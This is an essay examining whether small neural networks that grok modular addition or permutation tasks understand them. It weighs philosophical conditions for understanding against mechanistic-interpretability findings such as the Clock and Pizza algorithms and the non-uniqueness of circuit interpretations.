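*Conceptual understanding*, the lowest level, requires a *feature*, a pattern of internal activity that responds to one thing in its many forms. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and to pictures of it. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature influences what the model writes.

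*State-of-the-world understanding* connects features into facts, for example that Marie Curie was a physicist. Some facts change, such as the state of the board in a game of Othello. Othello-GPT is a network trained on lists of Othello moves without being given the rules or shown a board. Researchers could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, with error rates as low as 1.7%. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network produced moves that were legal on the new board.

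*Principled understanding* is the highest tier, where a model finds a compact circuit that connects facts. An *induction head* is a circuit that continues a repeated sequence by finding where the current word appeared before and copying what came next. This procedure is general enough to work even on random sequences, but Beckmann and Queloz consider it only a first step because it doesn't connect any facts.

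Beckmann and Queloz use the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed as their main example of real understanding. They call its understanding *crystallized*, because the frozen network can apply the principle it learned but can't discover another one when given a new kind of problem.

The paper then makes a stronger claim, that the circuit "functionally satisfies the main conditions for explanatory understanding" in recent epistemology. It lists these as explanatory connections, truth, unification, compression, grasp and justification. It covers all six in only one paragraph, although the claim is much easier to defend for some conditions than for others.

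### Does the circuit meet the conditions?

The case for *explanatory connections* is fairly good. One explanation of why 55 + 71 comes to 13 is that 113 steps make a full turn, so 55 steps followed by 71 end 13 steps past the start. In the network, the positions of 55 and 71 on each circle determine the position of their sum, which determines the answer, so the computation follows the same order as the explanation. But a process can follow that order without containing an explanation. For example, each domino in a row falls because the one before it fell, but the row doesn't contain an explanation of the collapse.

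*Truth* matters because someone can reach a right answer by a false rule, as when a pupil simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes. Beckmann and Queloz point out that the network relies on true trigonometric identities. It follows them only approximately, but that seems harmless, because physicists also understand orbits through approximations. A bigger problem is that philosophers usually apply this condition to beliefs. Like a good recipe, the network has a sound method, but nothing in it states the identity as a claim, so the method doesn't count as a true belief.

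The network does better on *unification*. One method produces every answer, and performance collapsed when Nanda and colleagues removed the key frequencies. The network combines five separate calculations, one for each circle, and Beckmann and Queloz compare this to the way language models pool many parallel mechanisms. But all five use the same principle, so it is reasonable to count them as one method.

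The network's method unifies less than Newton's laws, which connected phenomena that had looked quite different. The method connects only sums modulo 113 and doesn't relate them to ordinary addition or to sums with another modulus.

*Grasp* is the hardest condition. Beckmann and Queloz think it consists of certain abilities to draw inferences, and they think the network shows these abilities by answering every sum correctly, including sums that were not in its training data. They cite Hills, but the network has at most two of the six abilities she lists.

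Using a trigonometric identity may not amount to grasping it. Suppose a dial has 113 notches, numbered from zero. If we turn it from zero by 55 notches and then by another 71, it stops at 13. The dial conforms to the geometry of the circle, but we would not say that it grasps any geometry. A defender of the network could reply that the network represents the numbers and their sum in coordinates that its later layers use. But it does not represent the identity that links them, which describes how the weights turn one set of coordinates into another.

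This objection can't be decisive, because people also use rules without representing them. Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895 that a reasoner who had to add every rule of inference as a premise before using it would never reach a conclusion. Understanding a rule seems to depend on what else one can do with it. The network can use the identity for $\cos(\alpha + \beta)$ only for sums modulo 113, while a student who grasps it can work out the cosine of 75 degrees from the sines and cosines of 45 and 30 degrees.

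Researchers could test how general the network's skill is by giving it the coordinates of a point halfway between 55 and 56. If the network still added the angles correctly, this would suggest that its weights implement the identity itself and don't just match it at 113 positions. But a more general skill at adding angles would still fall short of seeing why the angles add as they do.

The argument for *justification* is the weakest. Beckmann and Queloz say that the circuit has wide scope, that the network uses it consistently, and that it reflects a pursuit of simplicity through weight decay. But a complete lookup table has the same scope and is just as consistent, and weight decay is a penalty that the researchers chose. Prieto and colleagues got networks to generalise without it, and it would be odd if those networks' answers were less justified for that reason.

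The networks that Varma and colleagues "ungrokked" also pose a difficulty for this claim, because someone who kept using a method for good reasons would not abandon it just because she was shown fewer examples.

### How much does the network compress?

Measured by raw storage, the network doesn't compress the addition table. The dimensions Nanda and colleagues give imply the following count, including the constants the middle layer adds.

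| Part of the network | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|
| Input table (114 symbols × 128 values) | 14,592 |
| Markers for the three input positions | 384 |
| Attention | 65,536 |
| Middle layer | 131,712 |
| Output layer (128 × 113) | 14,464 |
| Total | 226,688 |

That is nearly 18 weights for every sum. At the usual 32 bits per weight, the network takes up about 907 kilobytes, or about 81 times as much as an 11-kilobyte lookup table. This ratio would fall with a larger modulus, because the network's input and output layers grow in proportion to the modulus, while the table grows slightly faster than the square of the modulus. Above a modulus of about 1,200, a network of the same width would be smaller than the table, if it could still learn the task.

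For addition modulo 113, any compression must lie in how briefly we can describe what the network does. *From Approximation to Emergence* contrasts the full table of pairs with the single operation that generates it. Many programming languages can express that operation in nine characters, `(a+b)%113`. But the same expression also generates the contents of a lookup table, because the table has the same answers as the network. The short rule is a fact about the task, so it can't show that the network understands the task and the table doesn't. For that, we need to know whether the network's own workings are simple.

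DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, tried to measure this. They started from *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. No general procedure can compute it, but a compressed file sets an upper limit, since the file and its decompressor together make a program that reproduces the object. Compressing the weights directly hardly shrinks them, because most of their detail is noise from the random start and from training.

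DeMoss and colleagues therefore simplified each network before compressing it. They replaced its grids of weights with approximations built from fewer independent patterns, and rounded the numbers coarsely. They used an automated search to find the version with the smallest file that kept the loss on the training examples close to its original value. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those produced by simpler approaches.

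They applied the method to networks trained on arithmetic modulo 113, including one-layer networks for addition with the dimensions given above. Complexity rose while the networks memorised their examples and fell as they generalised. Networks trained without weight decay or any similar restraint stayed complex and never generalised. Ordinary compression showed almost no change in complexity throughout training.

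This is good evidence that the network's workings become simpler, but the measured fall is relative to an earlier peak. If ordinary compression barely shrinks the addition network's 907 kilobytes, and the 30- to 40-fold improvement applies to this network, the final file would be between 20 and 30 kilobytes, still about twice the size of the whole lookup table. The file size is only an upper limit, so a much shorter description may exist. The five-frequency formula that Nanda and colleagues found would fit on one line, although it leaves out some of what the network does.

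The tolerance in the main measurements is also loose. The simplified network's loss could differ from the original's by up to 1, and the loss on a wrong answer can be as low as 0.69, so a simplified network could get many sums wrong and still be within the tolerance. However, DeMoss and colleagues found the same rise and fall at other tolerances.

Their definition also differs from their procedure. They define a network's complexity as that of the simplest weights with nearly the same loss on the training data. Taken literally, this definition depends only on performance, so it would give the same value to a memorising network and a generalising one that fit their training examples equally well. The procedure distinguishes them only because it starts from each network's own weights and simplifies those. It therefore measures how a network is organised, which the argument depends on.

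Researchers disagree about when the compression happens. *Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) attributed grokking to compression and reported that compression came before generalisation. Its measure was related to how many different linear calculations a network performs across its inputs. In *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026), estimated complexity collapsed at the same time as accuracy jumped, in both a 48-layer network and a two-layer one. The paper calls this a universal feature of learning modular arithmetic, but two designs are limited evidence for that claim.

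*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) reports the opposite order to Liu and colleagues. Compression began only after accuracy on held-out examples had started to rise, in all 45 runs with one type of network and 28 of 29 with another. Forcing the weights into a simpler form didn't make grokking happen sooner. These studies measure different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But the last result suggests that networks may become simpler because they have learned a general method, whereas Beckmann and Queloz describe compression as enabling generalisation.

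Complexity also tends to fall when networks learn without grokking. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) reports that complexity tracked the learning curves of a small image-recognition network. So a fall in complexity alone isn't a sign that a network has found a principle.

The total complexity of a network should not decide whether it understands. Towards the end of circuit formation, the network that Nanda and colleagues studied had much of the general method but still held its memorised answers, so it had more to encode than it would later. A person who learns why the multiplication table works doesn't understand it less because she still remembers it. A compression account should apply only to the method that produces the answers.

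### A thinner kind of understanding

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, defends a more modest claim about the same kind of network. He proposes a technical notion, *systematic understanding*, which doesn't require language or consciousness and comes in degrees. A system has it with respect to some property of a subject if it meets four criteria:

1. Part of the system works as an adequate model of the subject.
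2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable links, which Freeborn calls *bridge principles*, connect the model to the subject.
4. The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

For modular addition, the property is the right answer for each pair. The bridge principles include the assignment of symbols to numbers and the rule that the highest score is the answer. Freeborn treats these conventions as part of the system, provided they are fixed in advance and run automatically. This helps with the problem that 112 readings of the symbols fit the table equally well, since the software around the network selects one of them. But it also means that some of what we credit to the system is the work of the people who wrote that software.

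A complete lookup table arguably meets every criterion except the ban on memorising, so the test for memorisation matters. Freeborn suggests checking whether predictions stay right when we change things that shouldn't matter. A complete table will always pass this test because it already contains every pair. He also requires that a model and whatever it leaves unexplained take less space to describe than the data alone. The 12,769 answers contain about 87,000 bits, while the network's weights take up more than seven million bits, so on raw storage the network fails this requirement too.

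Freeborn's most useful version of the test is whether a system's effective description gets longer in proportion to the number of examples. It does if the system memorises, but not if the system has a general method. Varma and colleagues found a similar contrast in how large the weights must grow with more examples.

Freeborn also trained his own two-layer network on 60% of the pairs modulo 113, and it reached nearly perfect accuracy on the rest. When he broke its scores down into waves, he found them concentrated on a few frequencies, and he concluded that the network was "correct for the right kind of reason".

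The wave analysis is weaker evidence against memorisation than it seems. The hand-built table network described earlier gives the right answer a score of 1 and every other answer 0. Its scores depend only on the sum of the two numbers, so just 113 of the 12,769 possible wave components are above zero. A network that only stores answers can therefore have scores that depend on the sum. However, the table network's components are not concentrated in a few frequencies, like the 20 components that Nanda and colleagues found. Freeborn's better evidence against memorisation is that the trained network succeeded on about 5,100 pairs that were not in its training data.

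Freeborn calls this kind of understanding *tacit* and compares it to that of a physicist who catches a ball without solving any equations, because her brain has picked up regularities in how balls move. This answers the objection that the network can't state its principle, but being able to catch a ball isn't enough to understand why it falls. Freeborn doesn't claim that it is, and he sets causal explanation aside. He adds that nothing suggests the network has a general grasp of arithmetic.

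He also thinks that most neural networks have only a *fractured* understanding, spread over many partial regularities that don't support one another. Before grokking, the addition network is "monstrous" in Votsis's sense. Afterwards it is unified, because the same method produces all its answers, and evidence that the method works for one pair is evidence that it works for others.

*Machine Understanding and Deep Learning Representation* (Tamir and Shech, 2023) draws three signs of understanding from the philosophical literature: robust and reliable performance, attention to relevant information, and well-structured representation. The addition network shows all three within its small domain. For example, it places 55 + 71 and 60 + 66 at the same point on every circle, keeping what matters for the answer and dropping the difference between the pairs. But Tamir and Shech don't think a neural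 network's estimates qualify as the mental activity of a minded agent, so for them these signs help us evaluate a machine but don't settle whether it has a mind.

### The Chinese Room and conscious grasp

John Searle's Chinese Room challenges the view that the right organisation is enough for understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagines himself answering questions in Chinese by following a rule book. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Block's machine stores its replies, so one can blame its lack of understanding on poor organisation, but Searle's argument applies to any program, because a person could carry it out by hand.

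A person could also do the addition network's calculations by hand. Suppose someone receives cards with two unfamiliar symbols, looks up 128 numbers for each, performs the calculations and hands back the symbol with the highest score. The middle layer alone could take 131,072 multiplications for each sum. The person would need ordinary arithmetic, but would not need to know that the symbols stood for numbers or that the procedure added them.

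The usual answer is the *systems reply*, which says that the person is only one part of a system that also includes the instructions and the paper, and that the whole system understands. Freeborn's framework allows this, since it can treat the room and the person together as the agent. Searle responded that he could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders can say that a system inside a person may understand things the person doesn't.

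The systems reply blocks Searle's inference, because a whole can have what a part lacks. But this gives us no reason to think that the whole understands, and for that we need an account of what understanding requires. Searle's argument also can't explain why the network seems to have an advantage over the table, since a person could run either by hand. Someone who accepts Searle's argument should say that the network is better organised but that neither understands anything.

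David Bourget thinks consciousness is missing in such cases. In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2017), he asks how grasping a thought differs from merely believing it. Someone who has never seen colours may believe that ripe tomatoes are red without grasping what she believes. Bourget argues that a theory that explains grasping by conscious experience is more plausible than one that explains it by the conclusions a person can draw. If he is right, a description of the network's circuit could not show that the network grasps anything unless it also showed that the network has experiences.

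Colour is a favourable example for this view, though, because the thought is partly about how things look. It's harder to say which experience someone needs to grasp that 113 steps round the circle lead back to the start. One person may picture a clock and another nothing, and both can follow the reasoning. Bourget's defenders could reply that both have the experience of seeing why it must be so. That is plausible, but the experience might be a result of grasping the point rather than the grasping itself.

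### The pocket calculator

The opposite worry is that accounts based on organisation set too low a standard for understanding. A pocket calculator also has a general method for addition, but hardly anyone thinks it understands arithmetic.

A digital circuit of about a hundred logic gates can do the network's task. It adds the two numbers in binary, subtracts 113, and keeps the result unless it is negative, in which case it keeps the original sum. This circuit seems to meet Beckmann and Queloz's conditions at least as well as the network does. Its steps follow the explanation that a sum of 126 gives 13 because 126 is 13 more than 113, and they rely on true facts about numbers. The same method works for all 12,769 sums and is far more compact than the network's 226,688 weights.

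One answer is that the network discovered its method, while engineers built the circuit's method into it. Beckmann and Queloz define principled understanding partly in terms of discovery. Learning history matters if we want to praise a learner, and it can be good evidence of how a system works. But if understanding requires discovery, then a new network into which an engineer copies the trained weights lacks the understanding credited to the original, even though the two differ only in how they got their weights.

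In some theories of representation, history does matter, because an internal state represents whatever it was selected to represent. Training can select a network's states, but engineers also select each part of a calculator for a purpose, so these theories don't favour the network over the calculator either.

Another answer is that understanding comes in degrees and the calculator has very little. But if we measure the degree by compression and scope, as Freeborn suggests, an ordinary calculator scores much higher than the network. It adds numbers with many digits, and can also subtract, multiply and divide. A defender of the network would need a different measure, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

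We could also accept that the calculator understands, in a thin sense. This is only a small problem for Freeborn, because he offers a technical notion and doesn't claim to capture the everyday one. It is a bigger problem for Beckmann and Queloz, who take their conditions from theories of human explanatory understanding. If a hundred logic gates can meet those conditions, Beckmann and Queloz are probably applying them too loosely. The later definition by Queloz and Beckmann, which centres understanding on sound circuitry that controls the outputs, also seems to imply that the calculator understands.

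Grasp is the condition to tighten, and we could do this by requiring that a system be able to use the connection between a sum and its answer for other purposes, such as finding an error or working out what a different modulus would change. That would exclude the lookup table, the calculator and also the trained network.

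## Different methods behind the same answers

Anyone who thinks understanding requires the right internal organisation needs a way to tell how a network is organised. This is hard even for networks that only do addition. Two of them can reach the same answers by different methods, and researchers with access to all of a network's weights have disagreed about which method it uses. A more general worry is that, without rules about what counts as finding an algorithm in a network, one can find almost any algorithm in almost any network.

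### The Clock and the Pizza

The Fourier multiplication algorithm adds the angles of two numbers, much as a clock hand turns through one interval and then another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues call it the *Clock*. They trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found that a small design change, holding the attention weights constant, led to another method, the *Pizza*. Attention weights normally vary with the input, which lets a network multiply one number's coordinates by the other's. With constant weights, attention could only add the two sets of coordinates.

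Both methods start with the two numbers on a circle, at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The Pizza then takes the point halfway between them, which lies inside the circle:

$$\tfrac12(\cos\alpha+\cos\beta)=\cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\,\cos\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

$$\tfrac12(\sin\alpha+\sin\beta)=\cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\,\sin\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre. For example, 55 + 71 and 0 + 13 both equal 13 modulo 113. On the circle with frequency 1, their midpoints lie in the directions of 200.7 and 20.7 degrees, on opposite sides of the centre. Doubling either angle and dropping any full turn gives 41.4 degrees, the position of 13.

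The network can double an angle without multiplying anything, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$. The two always have the same sign and never differ by more than a factor of $\sqrt2$. Two neurons can compute an absolute value if one passes on positive inputs and the other passes on negative inputs with the sign reversed. Trained networks use a more elaborate version of this method.

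The two methods give a candidate answer $c$ slightly different scores on each circle:

$$\text{Clock:}\quad \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

$$\text{Pizza:}\quad \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For 55 + 71 it is 0.90, which has little effect. But 35 + 91 also comes to 13, and those two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, so the factor is 0.014 and the circle provides almost no information about the answer. On the circle with frequency 14, the factor for the same pair is 0.98. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles so that some give a usable signal for pairs where others fail, whereas a Clock network needs them only to widen the margin between the correct answer and the alternatives.

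Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the networks apart. One of their measures compares how a candidate answer's score responds to a small change in the values stored for $a$ and to the same change in the values for $b$. The two responses should match in a Pizza, where only the total of the two sets of values matters, but generally not in a Clock, where the effect of changing $a$'s values depends on $b$'s. The average similarity between the responses was 99.37% in a typical Pizza network and 33.36% in a typical Clock network.

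Another measure is how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, relative to its variation over all pairs. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. The researchers also isolated each of the Pizza network's circles in turn. The Pizza formula then accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. Using only its three main circles, the Pizza network got 91.4% of sums right, while the Clock network needed at most three circles to get every sum right.

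A single-circle Pizza fails on pairs at particular distances, so its pattern of wrong answers reveals the method. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, that the usual contrast between studying behaviour and studying mechanisms is misleading, because the way a system fails can show which algorithm it runs. But an intact network with complete mastery has no wrong answers to study, so researchers have to damage it or look at its scores.

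A formula can fit scores well even when a different formula generated them. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the Clock's waves explain 81% of the variation in artificial scores generated by the Pizza formula, and vice versa. Someone who tried only one formula could easily take an 81% fit as evidence that the network uses it.

Zhong and colleagues then varied how strongly attention could depend on the input. As they increased this dependence, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock rather abruptly, and wider networks switched later. All the networks they compared reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs. Some seemed to be hybrids that used a Clock on some circles and a Pizza on others. By a strict criterion, only about a third of their one-layer transformers stored the numbers in circles at all, and only 6% to 12% of deeper ones did. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along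 a line or a curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks for later analysis.

Perfect accuracy on modular addition doesn't show which shape of wave a network uses to compute its answers. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* proves that three idealised networks, one built from cosine waves, one from square waves and one from a mixture of the two, all almost surely reach perfect accuracy on the task as their hidden layers grow without limit.

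### One template for many methods

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that this diversity is mostly superficial and that the networks all follow an approximate version of the *Chinese remainder theorem*, a result about splitting a large modulus into smaller ones. For example, 91 is 7 × 13. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. So one can add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately and finding the number that fits both results.

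A set of numbers that leave the same remainder is a *coset*. The theorem doesn't directly help with 113, because 113 is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. On the circle with frequency 14, the numbers within two steps of 13 are 110, 5, 21 and 29. On the circle with frequency 35, they are 42, 84, 55 and 97. Only 13 itself is within two steps of 13 on both circles. Real neurons respond to wider and fuzzier groups, so the network adds up evidence from several circles rather than eliminating candidates.

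They also worked out how many circles this takes. Suppose a network with modulus $n$ uses $m$ frequencies chosen at random. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than $\delta m$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For $n = 113$ and $\delta = 0.1$, four frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4. This is within the range of three to eight frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in the networks they trained. The required number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues saw this growth in trained networks of several designs.

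Their main evidence comes from single neurons. In the first layer, the input to almost every neuron is close to one wave in $a$ plus one wave in $b$, both at the same frequency. When they replaced neurons with these idealised waves, the networks still got every held-out pair right under many training conditions. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

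Whether this removes the difference between the Clock and the Pizza depends on how finely one describes a method. McCracken and colleagues compare their template to a search procedure that one programmer implements with a queue and another with a linked list. In an appendix, they place the template at the *computational* level, the most abstract of the three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr used to describe information processing. This level covers what a system computes and why that strategy works. The *algorithmic* level covers the representations and steps, and the *implementational* level covers the physical machinery. On this reading, the Clock and the Pizza share a template at the computational level but still differ at the algorithmic level.

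The template is still informative, because it excludes the hand-built table network and the hand-built rule network, neither of which uses waves to add.

Several of the same researchers later went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), arguing that Clock and Pizza networks don't differ much at the algorithmic level either. They took one trained network of each kind from those Zhong and colleagues had published and examined all the neurons with the same frequency together. In a true Clock, these neurons should receive the sum as a point on the edge of a circle. In both networks, their inputs instead filled a flat disc of midpoints, as in a Pizza. Across hundreds of further networks, the two designs gave nearly the same result. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally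 in practice".

If they are right, the usual account of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied needs revising, because in that account attention does part of the multiplying. But their experiments used modulus 59, and their theorem assumes that neurons receive simple waves. The measured differences between the two kinds of network also still need an explanation. They may be differences of degree within one mechanism.

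A network's scores aren't enough to identify its method. *Grokking Can Be Steered* includes networks for modulus 31 whose scores hardly depend on $a-b$, so they would count as Clocks under the test that Zhong and colleagues proposed. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that scores also hardly depend on $a-b$ in networks that receive the two numbers side by side and whose first layer keeps the two angles separate, whereas a Clock first adds them.

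All these accounts agree that the network uses a few circles to compute thousands of sums, which is the claim the ablation experiments support most directly. The accounts disagree about how the network combines two positions on a circle.

### Two readings of one permutation network

Researchers also disagreed about another task, this time even though they were studying networks of the same design trained in the same way. The task was to combine permutations, which are rearrangements of a fixed number of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, so the full table of combinations has 14,400 entries. Unlike in addition, the order of the two rearrangements can change the result.

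Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda gave the first interpretation in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), using *representation theory*. This turns each member of a group into a matrix (a grid of numbers) so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two members. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle, and multiplying them adds the angles. They concluded that the networks use this method for groups in general, so that a network given two permutations would turn them into matrices, multiply these and compare the product with each candidate answer. A formula based on this method fitted addition better than permutations. It accounted for 95 to 98% of the variation in the scores given to candidate answers by four networks trained on addition modulo 113, but only 59% in one of those trained on permutations of five objects.

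Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the experiment and came to "completely different conclusions". They noticed that the inputs to almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of some subgroup. One kind of neuron checks whether the combined permutation moves the object in place 5 to place 1. This happens only if the place to which the first permutation moves that object is the same as the place from which the second permutation moves an object to place 1. The neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 according to the first of these places, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 according to the second. If the places match, the two numbers cancel and the neuron outputs zero, so it fires only when the object doesn't end up in place 1. A partner neuron with the signs reversed detects the mismatches that the first neuron misses. Twenty-five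 checks of this kind, one for each pair of starting and ending places, are enough to identify any permutation of five objects.

So one group of researchers interpreted the computation as matrix multiplication and another as a set of matching tests, even though both could read every weight, run every input and delete any component. Stander and colleagues themselves concluded that it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about such interpretations, even in such a simple setting.

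Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that explains both readings. They extracted the four corners of a tetrahedron from the weights of a network trained on permutations of four objects. Every permutation of four objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron that shuffles its corners. Readers can find matrices in the network because each of these movements is a matrix, and cosets because each movement sends every corner to a definite place. With five objects, the network uses five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

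Wu and colleagues turned this explanation into a proof of the network's accuracy so that they wouldn't have to rely on how convincing it looked. Their program uses the explanation to build an idealised network and calculates, for each input, how far the right answer's score is above the next highest. It then works out how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the difference is too small to change which answer scores highest, the real network must get that input right. Running every input through the network would also prove its accuracy, but a good explanation should provide a shortcut.

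For permutations of five objects, the method ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. With the two earlier explanations alone, Wu and colleagues could not get any useful guarantee. This is good evidence that their account includes something missing from the other two. For the other 55% of networks, the explanation may be incomplete or the estimates may be too conservative.

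Researchers don't agree on what to conclude from the dispute. Wu and colleagues describe their account as a step towards unifying the two readings. McCracken and colleagues instead say that Stander and colleagues refuted the claim that the first reading is universal, and they conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets.

### The same picture drawn in two ways

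The Clock and the Pizza are both tidy methods. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, describe a starker contrast between networks with the same outputs. Each network draws a picture by taking the coordinates of a point and outputting the colour there, so anyone can check the whole picture point by point, as with the addition table.

Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a set of random variations. Over many generations, visitors arrived at a skull, a butterfly and an apple without setting out to draw any particular picture. Kumar and colleagues then used ordinary training to make other networks reproduce the same pictures almost exactly.

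Kumar and colleagues compared what happened when they changed one weight at a time in each network. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made an eye wink, while the rest of the skull stayed intact. In the trained network, changing single weights mostly warped the picture in ways that didn't correspond to any part of a skull. They call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should vary separately affect one another.

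This comparison is persuasive evidence that networks with identical outputs can be organised very differently inside. It is weaker evidence about training in general, since it covers a few small networks and the evolved ones had an unusual history. It also relies on a person to judge which changes to a skull image are meaningful.

The addition networks show that ordinary training doesn't always produce a patchwork. Their neurons fall into groups by frequency, and each group contributes to every sum. But these networks have no equivalent of the weight that opens the skull's mouth. For example, no single weight sets the modulus, whereas a few edits would change it in the hand-built rule network. If understanding a task involves representing separately the things that could have been different, the trained network is poorly organised for understanding addition, even though it is well organised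 for giving answers.

### Finding any algorithm in any network

In these cases, researchers hoped that more careful work would reveal how a network really operates. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of evidence guarantee a single answer. They trained very small networks on logical functions and searched exhaustively for explanations. Several circuits within one network could reproduce its behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. They also started from candidate algorithms and looked for matching activity in the network. More than one algorithm fitted, and a single algorithm could fit in more than one place.

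A network that detects whether exactly one of two switches is on can be read in two ways. One neuron fires if at least one switch is on, another fires only if both are, and the output subtracts the second from the first. The neurons compute "or" and "and" if firing means "true", but "neither" and "not both" if silence does. Both readings describe the same events and predict the same results, so the ambiguity is as harmless as a change of notation. It would be more serious if two readings predicted different effects from altering the network.

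In a standard test of whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers first translate the network's internal activity into the algorithm's steps. They then copy part of that activity from a run on one input into a run on another. If the output always changes as the algorithm predicts, they conclude that the network implements it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, some translation will match any network to any algorithm if the translation can be as complicated as we like. They also found translations that passed the test perfectly for language models with random weights, on a task those models could not do.

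If different inputs produce different internal states in a network, a sufficiently complex translation can assign each state whatever meaning the algorithm needs. The network can then pass the test because of computation done by the translation rather than by the network itself.

Suppose, for example, someone claims that the table network first computes the ordinary sum and then reduces it modulo 113. The codebook lists the neuron for 55 + 71 under 126 and the neuron for 60 + 70 under 130. To test the claim, we run the network on 55 + 71 but replace the activity of its middle layer with the activity from 60 + 70. If the claim is right, the answer should be 17, because 130 − 113 = 17, and the network does answer 17. The network will pass every such test, although it never adds anything.

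This problem is familiar in philosophy. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every *finite automaton*, a simple abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states. Suppose a machine passes through the states A, B, A and B. A rock is in a slightly different physical condition at each of four moments. If we label its conditions at the first and third moments A, and those at the second and fourth B, the rock goes through the same sequence. John Searle claimed in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it had the right structure. He concluded that computation exists only relative to an observer.

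The usual reply, which David Chalmers developed in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), is that a computer must also do the right thing in circumstances that don't arise. Putnam's codebook describes only what the rock did, not what it would have done from a different starting state. But the test that Sutter and colleagues examined puts networks into states they would not otherwise have reached, and an unrestricted translation still makes the test trivial. Chalmers also required that separate parts of the machine's state correspond to separate parts of the object. Sutter's result suggests that a requirement of this kind is essential, because it limits which translations we may use.

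The most common limit is to allow only simple translations, usually *linear* ones, which are weighted sums of the neurons' activity. This excludes many elaborate codebooks, but not the one for the table network, where we can recover the ordinary sum by weighting each neuron by the sum it stands for. The limit helps more if the causal test also changes nothing in the layer except the quantity in question. Suppose we read the final answer from the middle layer as a single weighted sum and change that quantity from 13 to 17. The rule network's answer changes to 17. In the table network, the same change is spread thinly over thousands of neurons, and the answer stays at 13.

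Allowing only linear translations also has drawbacks. A linear translation can recover a number's coordinates on the trained network's circles, but no weighted sum of those coordinates gives the number itself as a quantity. Whether we say that the network represents 55 or only some points on circles therefore depends partly on the translations we allow. Some networks may also encode information in a more complicated form, which we would miss if we ruled out complicated translations. This is the dilemma in the title of Sutter's paper.

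Another remedy is to test whether a translation generalises. Researchers can build it from some inputs and test it on the rest, just as they test the networks themselves. A codebook with a separate entry for each internal state gives no prediction for a state it doesn't list, whereas a translation such as "read the angle from these two directions" gives one for every state. 	Held-out inputs therefore help to detect an interpretation that has only memorised its examples. The proofs that Wu and colleagues constructed provide a similar check, since an explanation that treats every input separately won't be any faster than checking them all.

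### Which differences should count

Organisation may still be useful as a condition of understanding, but this rules out the simplest version. "The network understands addition if it implements an algorithm for addition" is empty if any translation is allowed, because even networks with random weights would meet it. The condition has to specify which translations are allowed and how detailed the match must be.

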